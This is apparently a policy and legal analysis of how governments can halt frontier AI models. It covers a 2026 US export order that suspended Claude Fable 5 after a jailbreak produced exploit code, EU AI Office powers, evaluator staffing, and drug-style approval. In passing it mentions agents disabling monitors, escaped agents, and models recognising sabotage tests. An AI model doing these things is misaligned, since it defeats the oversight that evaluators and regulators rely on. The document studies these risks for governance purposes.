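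Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes instead that AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophes, which might lead them to insure each other, as many large American law firms do. AI companies understand the technology better than ordinary insurers, and each would have reason to watch the others for recklessness. They would also have reason to inspect their competitors' secrets, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt all of them.

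Insurance is therefore more promising for harms like the attack on Hugging Face than for the loss of control over a powerful model. It could also be combined with IVOs, which CSIS recommends that governments license as well. An insurer that hired an IVO would want to know about a model's faults, at least those that could cost the insurer money.

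## The United States order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to order Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A month later, sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. The government can already use export law to block a release, though on doubtful legal ground, and its power to stop a training run is weaker still.

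### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The administration had already tried and failed to stop the release, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

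Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

Lutnick required a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and gave no reason. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

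Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not block only the people the order covered. A user in Chicago might be a citizen, a permanent resident or a student on a visa, and the order barred only the student from using Fable. Because the order took effect immediately, the company disabled both models for all customers that evening.

The fullest account of the government's reasons comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only when Anthropic refused.

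Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Later testing supported this view. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

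Both sides could be right about the facts they emphasise, because a jailbreak can be real and still add little to what an attacker could already do. The important comparison is between a jailbroken Fable and the tools already available. Anthropic's tests made this comparison directly and suggest that the difference was small. But Anthropic had a great deal to lose from the opposite result, and the government has not published its own analysis.

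Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

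By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department shut down a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

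### What export law can reach

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send one without the public consultation that a general rule requires, and has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The rule Lutnick cited concerns exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds his use of the rule odd, since the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain what military use the models made possible. Lutnick also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

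It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. The law does treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein considers three things that Commerce might be controlling:

- The model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, are the easiest to fit within the law. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
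- Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build something like a hacking tool. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.
- Access to the running model is what the order actually cut off, and this reading has the weakest support. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access to technology isn't a release of it.

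The House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far. The government's best reply is that access could give a foreign competitor some of the technology itself through distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of another model's answers. The Harvard essay counters that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

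Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. The Harvard essay analysed the published letter and called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may no longer have a reason to settle the question.

Export law is even less suited to stopping a training run. Commerce could keep foreign researchers away from the weights, which might seriously disrupt a company that depends on those researchers, but it could not easily stop American employees from training a model in an American data centre. The June order also left those employees free to use Mythos 5 to help develop its successor, so it did not restrict the activity that matters most for scaling.

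Export controls are poorly suited to misalignment because they keep technology away from dangerous recipients, and a misaligned model may be dangerous no matter who uses it. An order based on evidence that Fable had sabotaged its users' work would fit a rule about foreign military intelligence even less well than one based on the jailbreak.

### Other federal powers

The government has at least four other powers that it might try to use, but Congress designed none of them for this purpose.

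| Power | Could it stop a training run? | Could it stop a release? | Strength of the legal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Only indirectly, by excluding foreign staff | Yes, in practice | Plausible for weights, doubtful for ordinary use |
| Emergency economic powers | Probably not | Perhaps for foreign users | Weak |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by diverting computing power | Probably not | Untested, and weak if the reason is the model's danger |
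| Procurement designations | No | No, but they can remove customers | Better for the government's own purchases than for pressure on other buyers |
| Federal Trade Commission | Only if the run itself threatens consumers | Possibly | Good against deception, untested against catastrophic risk |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions involving foreigners. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so this law may reach remote access more easily than export controls do. But it also protects "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify. An existing emergency order on information technology is also a poor basis because it targets imports from foreign adversaries. According to the Harvard essay, this route is even shakier than the one Lutnick took. When an American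 company trains a model in the United States, there are also few foreign transactions to block.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more control over activity inside the country, letting him put government orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. He might allocate a developer's data centre to military work, leaving the developer without enough computing power for a training run. A distant precedent is from 1951, when officials used the Act to halt the manufacture of colour televisions and save resources for the Korean War. But they were responding to a shortage, and nobody claimed that the televisions were dangerous. A president who diverted chips because a model was misaligned would have to persuade a court that the purpose was to secure defence supplies. President Biden used the Act more modestly in 2023 to make developers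 report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Procurement powers control what the government buys, and sometimes what its contractors may use. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", so the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use the company's products. *Fable's Return and Fallout* explains that Anthropic had refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic sued. The designation did not stop Anthropic from training or releasing models, and it penalised the company for keeping its safeguards.

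The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices and ask a federal court for an injunction. If a developer lied about how safe its model was, the commission could plausibly try to stop it from selling the model on those terms. To show that a practice is unfair, the commission must prove that it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In 2023 it used this power to get the Rite Aid pharmacy chain banned from using facial recognition for five years, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In that case the harm had already happened, whereas a training run usually has no customers yet. The commission might still have an argument if the run's agents attacked other companies' websites. The FTC is already among the bodies investigating alleged harms from AI,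 according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### Voluntary review, with a threat behind it

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a much gentler procedure. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Government agencies measure those capabilities with classified tests. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive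 Order* (2026).

Trump's order states that its section on frontier models is not intended to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so Lutnick could impose a licence requirement without formally contradicting the president. Still, a developer reading the order on 2 June would have had little reason to expect such a requirement on 12 June.

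Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary procedure, S&P Global (2026) reports. His remark makes a voluntary review much harder to refuse. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI said the government reviews of its model were not sustainable, according to Axios.

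These reviews concern cyber capabilities, so a model could pass one and still be badly aligned.

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the chairman of the FTC is one of three other senior members. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's role should be, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. It will also examine how companies report breaches and other incidents, and how agencies could respond better with their existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

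The Force has no announced power to block a model. Its report could still matter a great deal if it recommends which agency should use export controls or other existing powers, and when. Clayton, a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has experience regulating an industry but not judging AI models. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which gives little reason to expect him to recommend many new ways to hold models back.

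### How well the improvised gate worked

The government's letter took Fable offline within hours, three days after the model's release. No other outside body described so far has stopped a frontier model that fast, and the speed would have been valuable if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed. Restoring access took 18 days. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, this was a clear case of wrongful delay for a product with, by the company's count, hundreds of millions of users. Some of them were security teams who used the models to find and fix vulnerabilities.

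Nobody outside the government knew what standard Fable had failed. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for a standard in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They wanted to know which evidence he had relied on, whether he had applied the same test to comparable models, what would persuade him to lift the controls, and who would decide. Without answers, OpenAI and Google couldn't tell whether their own models might face the same controls. Anthropic warned that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody yet knows how to prevent all jailbreaks.

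Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks as a partial remedy. It would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added capability. The scale would narrow a regulator's discretion, but it would apply to the same companies that are writing it.

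The expertise behind the order is hard to judge. Kessler said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said there had been no interagency review, because this kind of letter doesn't need one. For an ordinary export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments would have taken part. Lutnick also didn't need agreement from the National Security Agency, although it probably knows more about cyberattacks than anyone else in government and Trump had just given its director the job of deciding which models were covered.

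Anthropic had no independent body to appeal to. It could apply to the Commerce Department for a licence, negotiate with the department or sue. It chose to negotiate. Suing would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to argue instead that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

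The case also suggests that a developer may depend on the government's goodwill, a problem that the usual worry about regulatory capture leaves out. Anthropic was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's designation. After the June order, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated and said events kept proving the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, and he lifted the controls within three weeks. But with no published standard and no appeal, a developer has no good way to tell a safety decision from a political one. A friendlier administration could use the same discretion to favour a company.

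### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on when the government may halt a model. Under the draft, officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

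Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models, and would have to report an imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours. Commerce would then need an order from a judge of the federal District Court for the District of Columbia to suspend the model. No other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use. The draft would also replace some state rules on audits and incident reports.

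| | June order | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Threshold | None published | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, from one of three causes |
| Who assesses the risk | Commerce, by its own account | Licensed auditors and the Secretary | Registered evaluators, Commerce and then the judge |

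The draft would probably have kept Fable online. Lutnick would have had to show a judge that the jailbreak created an imminent risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic could have answered that Haiku 4.5 wrote the same exploit. Federal judges can act quickly, issuing temporary orders within days or even hours. They know little about AI, but they hear both sides and give reasons for their decisions, whereas Anthropic got neither a hearing nor reasons in June.

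The same protections would make it hard to stop a model over poor alignment, because the draft, like the FRONTIER Act, requires an imminent risk. Press accounts mainly describe the court as able to block a model's release or use, while the ban on other agencies explicitly covers development too. If the text matches those accounts, there might be no federal body with clear power to stop a training run. The ban could also remove some of the already weak powers described above.

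Critics have objected to the proposal's thresholds and its source. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* cites reporters who called $1 billion and 50 people high thresholds, and notes that a company the law would regulate wrote the draft. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that evaluators paid by the laboratories would have a conflict of interest, even though the draft forbids tying their pay to the result. The Gujarat experiment is substantial evidence for that objection.

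Anthropic answers that the draft puts into legal form a policy framework the company has promoted openly since June, and calls the measures "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The draft's numbers also resemble those in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, and in the FRONTIER Act. After the June order, a developer could also reasonably want a judge between itself and a hostile official.

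But Amodei has asked for more than the draft provides. In an essay published days before Lutnick's letter, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment found "to present unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. This standard is broader than the draft's, because a risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent. In his second essay on pacing, he proposed extending the government's power to training runs. Congress could keep the draft's judge and evaluators but adopt Amodei's standard, which would give the court a reason to act before a poorly aligned model helped to train its successor.

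## The European AI Office and the staffing of government evaluators

The European Union has a law of the kind Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier model, require its developer to reduce a risk, and have the model taken off the EU market. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles most of this enforcement. But developers don't need the office's approval before they train or release a model. The office also has far fewer specialists than the companies it supervises.

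### What the Commission may do

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group. Developers must notify the Commission of these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

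The AI Act sets out the Commission's powers in Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (corrective measures) and 101 (fines). Suppose the AI Office hears that model A's agents have been disabling their monitors. It can first demand the developer's test results and incident records. If these are inconclusive, it can consult a board of member states and then test A, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to do so. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the developer to improve monitoring, or to restrict, withdraw or recall A. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

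Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Basing the cap on the previous year favours fast-growing companies. A developer that took in €10 billion last year and now takes in €40 billion a year could pay at most €300 million, or 0.75% of its current turnover.

In July, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lets it demand access to everything a developer's employees can reach, including the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it. METR and Apollo had to negotiate for such access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train for them.

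Under the same regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This power is the closest thing to an emergency veto. It could take effect nearly as fast as Lutnick's letter about Fable, but it would be based on a published law written for AI models.

These powers mostly concern the European market. A developer that withdrew model A from Europe could still use it in California to build model B. The Commission might try to restrict that work as a mitigation measure, but the Act doesn't clearly authorise this and nobody has tested it. Withdrawal is also a weak remedy for misalignment, because a misaligned agent can attack a European company from an American data centre even if Europeans can't buy the model.

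### The code of practice and the scientific panel

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how developers can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission considers a signatory's commitments when it sets a fine.

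Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, points to a measure in the code that lets signatories continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. In effect, developers certify themselves, using criteria that they have largely written. The AI Office can question the finding later, but the developer doesn't have to wait for its answer.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt the AI Office to look more closely at a model. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect, even without proof, that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* says this takes a simple majority of all members, so at least 31 experts would have to agree. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer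 on its behalf.

The panel, whose members include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, gives the Commission some of the expertise it lacks, but the panel can't stop anything itself. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers but doesn't have to, though ignoring the alert would embarrass it if the model later caused harm.

### Models used only inside a company

It is unclear whether the Act covers a model used only inside the company that developed it, and Pistillo gives arguments on both sides. One argument for coverage is that the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". If Anthropic let its staff in Dublin use an internal assistant built on an unreleased model, the assistant might count. The Act also covers models placed on the market "in the course of a commercial activity". Similar wording in other EU product rules is interpreted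 broadly enough to include use in a company's own business, and the Commission's guidelines mention some internal uses as examples.

Developers have two good grounds for arguing that the Act does not cover internal use. First, it exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and a model that only helps to build its successor looks a lot like a research tool. Second, it exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo concludes that internal use could trigger the Act unless the first exemption applies, and that testing before internal use probably falls outside the Act.

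The research exemption may matter most for an alignment gate, because it could cover the use of a model to help build the next one. The gap is narrower for models that a developer intends to release, because its duties for those also apply during development. Signatories of the code also promise to tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop or evaluate other models. But a company could keep its best model for research and sell only weaker ones.

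The Commission has given slightly different accounts of when the Act applies. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, says that it covers a model's whole life cycle. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply it during testing unless a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think that even applying the Act in that case would stretch the law, because they read it as covering only models already on the market.

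### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data, so most of the companies in the widely reported total were not asked about safety.

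On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen explains the second round of questions in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She says that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She adds that the companies don't always know what their own agents are doing. A supervisor that relies on developers' reports will therefore miss incidents the developers haven't noticed.

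By early December the Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these powers. On 2 December it sent questions to Apple, Google and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) shows that it used a different law, the Digital Services Act. The slow start is partly deliberate. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. Four months is also a short time for a new regulator. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra during those months, while the Commission was still gathering information.

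### Staff, money and access

By May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos but still had no access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no legal power to demand access, had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission hadn't yet decided which of its departments would use it. The Commission could only request access to models because its enforcement powers were still three months away.

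| | European AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 38 staff added in summer 2026, to an office planned in 2024 at about 140 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025, after £100 million of initial funding in 2023 | Budget of $15 million a year |
| Pay | EU staff scales | Up to about £145,000 in job advertisements from 2025 | Main federal scale stops just below $200,000 |
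| Access to models | Legal right, for models the Act covers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power over a release | Commission can require withdrawal from the EU market | None | None of its own |

The European figure comes partly from KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, which reports that the 38 new staff will monitor AI companies. Many of their colleagues do other work, such as promoting the use of AI in industry. Sexton (2026) gives the American figure in *Check Before Launch* and considers it too small for systematic assessments.

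The developers are much larger than the government evaluators. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in November, and it is moving well over twice as many people to security, alignment and monitoring as the AI Office's 38 recruits. Its planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, about 13 times the American center's annual budget. Even METR raised commitments in six months worth more than four times that budget.

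### How the imbalance reproduces itself

Pay is the simplest cause. Senior researchers at frontier developers often earn more than $300,000 in salary alone, and their shares can be worth far more. A government that wants to hire them has to offer something else, such as the chance to influence policy. If each specialist cost the American center $300,000 including overheads, its $15 million would pay for 50 people, or 15 at $1 million each, leaving nothing for computing power.

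Evaluators also need computing power, because agents have to attempt long tasks many times before the results mean much. The EU has partly solved this problem. The Commission can specify the speed and capacity at which a developer must make its model available, so it can run tests on the developer's machines, though it would still have to develop them.

Access to unreleased models may be the developers' hardest advantage to copy. Evaluators learn what goes wrong in the newest models by working with them every day, and most of the people who do so are employed by developers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, writes that the US government currently lacks model access, frontier testing methods and the developers' talent. It has classified intelligence and weapons expertise, but she doubts that agencies can easily share these with model testers.

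Staff who move between developers and government carry some of this knowledge with them. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK institute to lead its research. Hiring people like him is probably the quickest way for a government to catch up. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American center's predecessor, went the other way and joined Anthropic in 2025. Such departures are legal and common, but they mean that officials may be judging a future employer. A long ban on them would reduce this risk but make government jobs even harder to fill.

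The Commission faces the same trade-off with outside experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The rule doesn't automatically disqualify them, but the Commission loses some of the few people who know these models well if it applies the rule strictly, and may rely on evaluators who need the developer's goodwill if it applies it loosely.

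### The UK institute

The UK institute shows that a government can build a respected team of evaluators within a few years. It started with much more money than its American counterpart, paid technical staff well above normal civil service rates, and put people from the laboratories in senior positions. Developers then had a reason to cooperate because the institute could find problems they had missed.

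In its case study on sabotage, by Souly and colleagues, the institute also showed that models could recognise the sabotage tests, which the developers had not told the public. It did this by comparing its simulations with its own staff's real use of AI models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have made that comparison without the institute's records. The institute found no sabotage, but the models' ability to recognise the tests gave readers a good reason to discount that result, which would have sounded far more reassuring on its own.

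But the institute depends on what each company chooses to show it. Its findings about OpenAI are incomplete because it lacked access to GPT-5's full reasoning. With the Commission's powers, it could have demanded more access.

It isn't obvious that Britain should give the institute those powers. Developers may be open with it partly because it can't stop them, and if it could block a release, they might share less and rely more on lawyers. But the voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the companies like it, and it is likely to be weakest when the findings are worst. A sensible compromise would give the institute a legal right to the access it already gets in good cases, and give a separate body the power to block a model.

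### Proposed remedies and their costs

Sexton wants Congress to give the American center at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times its current budget. That is small by the industry's standards, about half of what Anthropic plans to spend each year with Accenture. He also wants someone to be required to decide, before each release, whether to block the model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary stop a model in an emergency, but it doesn't require anyone to make that decision.

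Funding matters even more if the law sets a deadline. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, published in June, would require developers to submit their models to the center before release. Khan points out that the center couldn't block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it ran out of time. An understaffed center would then delay no releases and certify very little. Without a deadline, the same shortage would delay safe models as well as unsafe ones. Khan leaves it to policymakers to decide who should do the assessments, but notes that with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

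In Europe, an open letter described by Uuk urges governments to support the whole range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, also want the EU to be able to check what developers say about their computing power and test results. The European Commission has started on this by appointing a lead scientific adviser and inviting bids for outside technical help, including on evaluating agents. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

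These environments are expensive and also create a security risk. If the Commission held a copy of a frontier model's weights, it would become another target for spies and thieves. Testing on the developer's premises avoids that risk but makes it easier for the developer to watch the tests. A cheaper option is to let the developer's staff do some of the regulator's work, as aviation authorities have long done, but this gives up much of the independence a public evaluator is supposed to provide.

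Higher budgets won't solve the scientific problem. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and under OpenAI's blueprint the center would develop such measures with the companies it evaluates. A well-funded government team could spot a weak safety case and argue with the developer on equal terms, but it would still have to judge models that may behave differently when they detect a test.

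## Drug approval as a model, and the unequal blame for two kinds of error

The European Commission needs a reason to act against a model, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it. Some well-known figures want the same for AI. Geoffrey Hinton said in October 2026 that drug makers do about $1 billion worth of work to convince the FDA, and that such a process "seems like the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Amodei has also compared AI to drugs, though *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that his preferred model is the aviation regulator.

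Requiring someone to approve each model doesn't settle how sure that person should be before approving it. Approving too easily and refusing too easily both do harm, and for decades drug regulators have been blamed much more for one than for the other.

### How the FDA's gate works

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug for infections after testing its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) uses this story to introduce a detailed plan for approving AI models. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies must wait for FDA approval and show that a drug is effective as well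 as safe.

The company seeking approval, known as the sponsor, first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then asks to begin trials on people, and the FDA has 30 days to block them. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen healthy volunteers and looks for dangerous effects. Phase 2 moves to patients, often a few hundred, and phase 3 may involve several thousand. Each phase exposes more people to the drug, but only after the previous phase has given some reason to think it safe. The sponsor runs and pays for the trials, and the FDA follows their design and results. The trials can take up to a decade in total.

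A review team then usually has 6 to 10 months to examine the evidence and decide. It may consult an outside advisory committee but doesn't have to follow the committee's advice. After approval, the FDA can demand more trials, change the warnings or withdraw the drug.

The sponsor carries the burden of proof throughout, so a drug with inconclusive evidence stays off the market. Evidence about alignment is nearly always inconclusive, so who carries the burden of proof could decide most cases.

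Since 1992 sponsors have also paid user fees, now more than $4 million for a full application, which help pay for reviewers. In return the FDA aims to decide most standard applications within ten months and urgent ones within six. The sponsor pays whether or not the drug is approved, and the drug isn't automatically approved if the FDA misses the deadline. But the FDA negotiates these targets with the industry, and Congress has to renew the fees every five years, so the agency can't ignore complaints about delay. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, which would let a developer release a model if the government missed its deadline, looks more like the 1938 rule than the current one.

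### Two proposals for a government gate

Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration whose permission developers would need for any training run above 10^26 computing operations. No model had passed that threshold when he wrote. He borrows most of the procedure from aviation regulation and some from drug regulation.

Suppose a developer wants to train model B. It applies for a training authorisation by submitting B's design, a timetable, forecasts of B's abilities at several points during training, its safety measures, and the security of its data centres. A board of officials and independent experts checks the forecasts and decides whether training may start. If B already matches the best existing models a third of the way through training, the board can pause the run. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer agree on a list of requirements and a plan for testing them. The developer runs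 the tests and argues that B meets each requirement. The agency, which has full access to B, repeats a sample of the tests, preferably keeping its choice of sample secret. If the board is satisfied, it issues a document listing B's permitted uses. Every other use is illegal, even for the developer's own staff.

This covers all three places for a gate, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor the European law clearly does. But the first gate mainly concerns what B will be able to do and whether anyone could steal it. The board would not have to find that model A, which might write much of B's code, was aligned well enough to help. That requirement would be easy to add to the application but much harder to satisfy.

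Salvador grades each obstacle by depth. Those he calls "deep" include writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets them, and preventing secret use inside a company. An aviation rule can require emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after a landing, but nobody knows how to write a comparably exact rule for alignment. The computing threshold will also become outdated, because smaller models keep improving: a model with 7 billion parameters in late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Salvador also assumed that developers would release a new generation every year or two. OpenAI now releases a model about every two months, so a ten-month review would span about five releases.

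Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way in August 2026, proposes a simpler approval process. Either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or a licensed private auditor would decide whether each model passes before its release, and a model that failed could not be sold. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a new model first, and evaluators would consult the intelligence agencies, whose classified information might change the decision.

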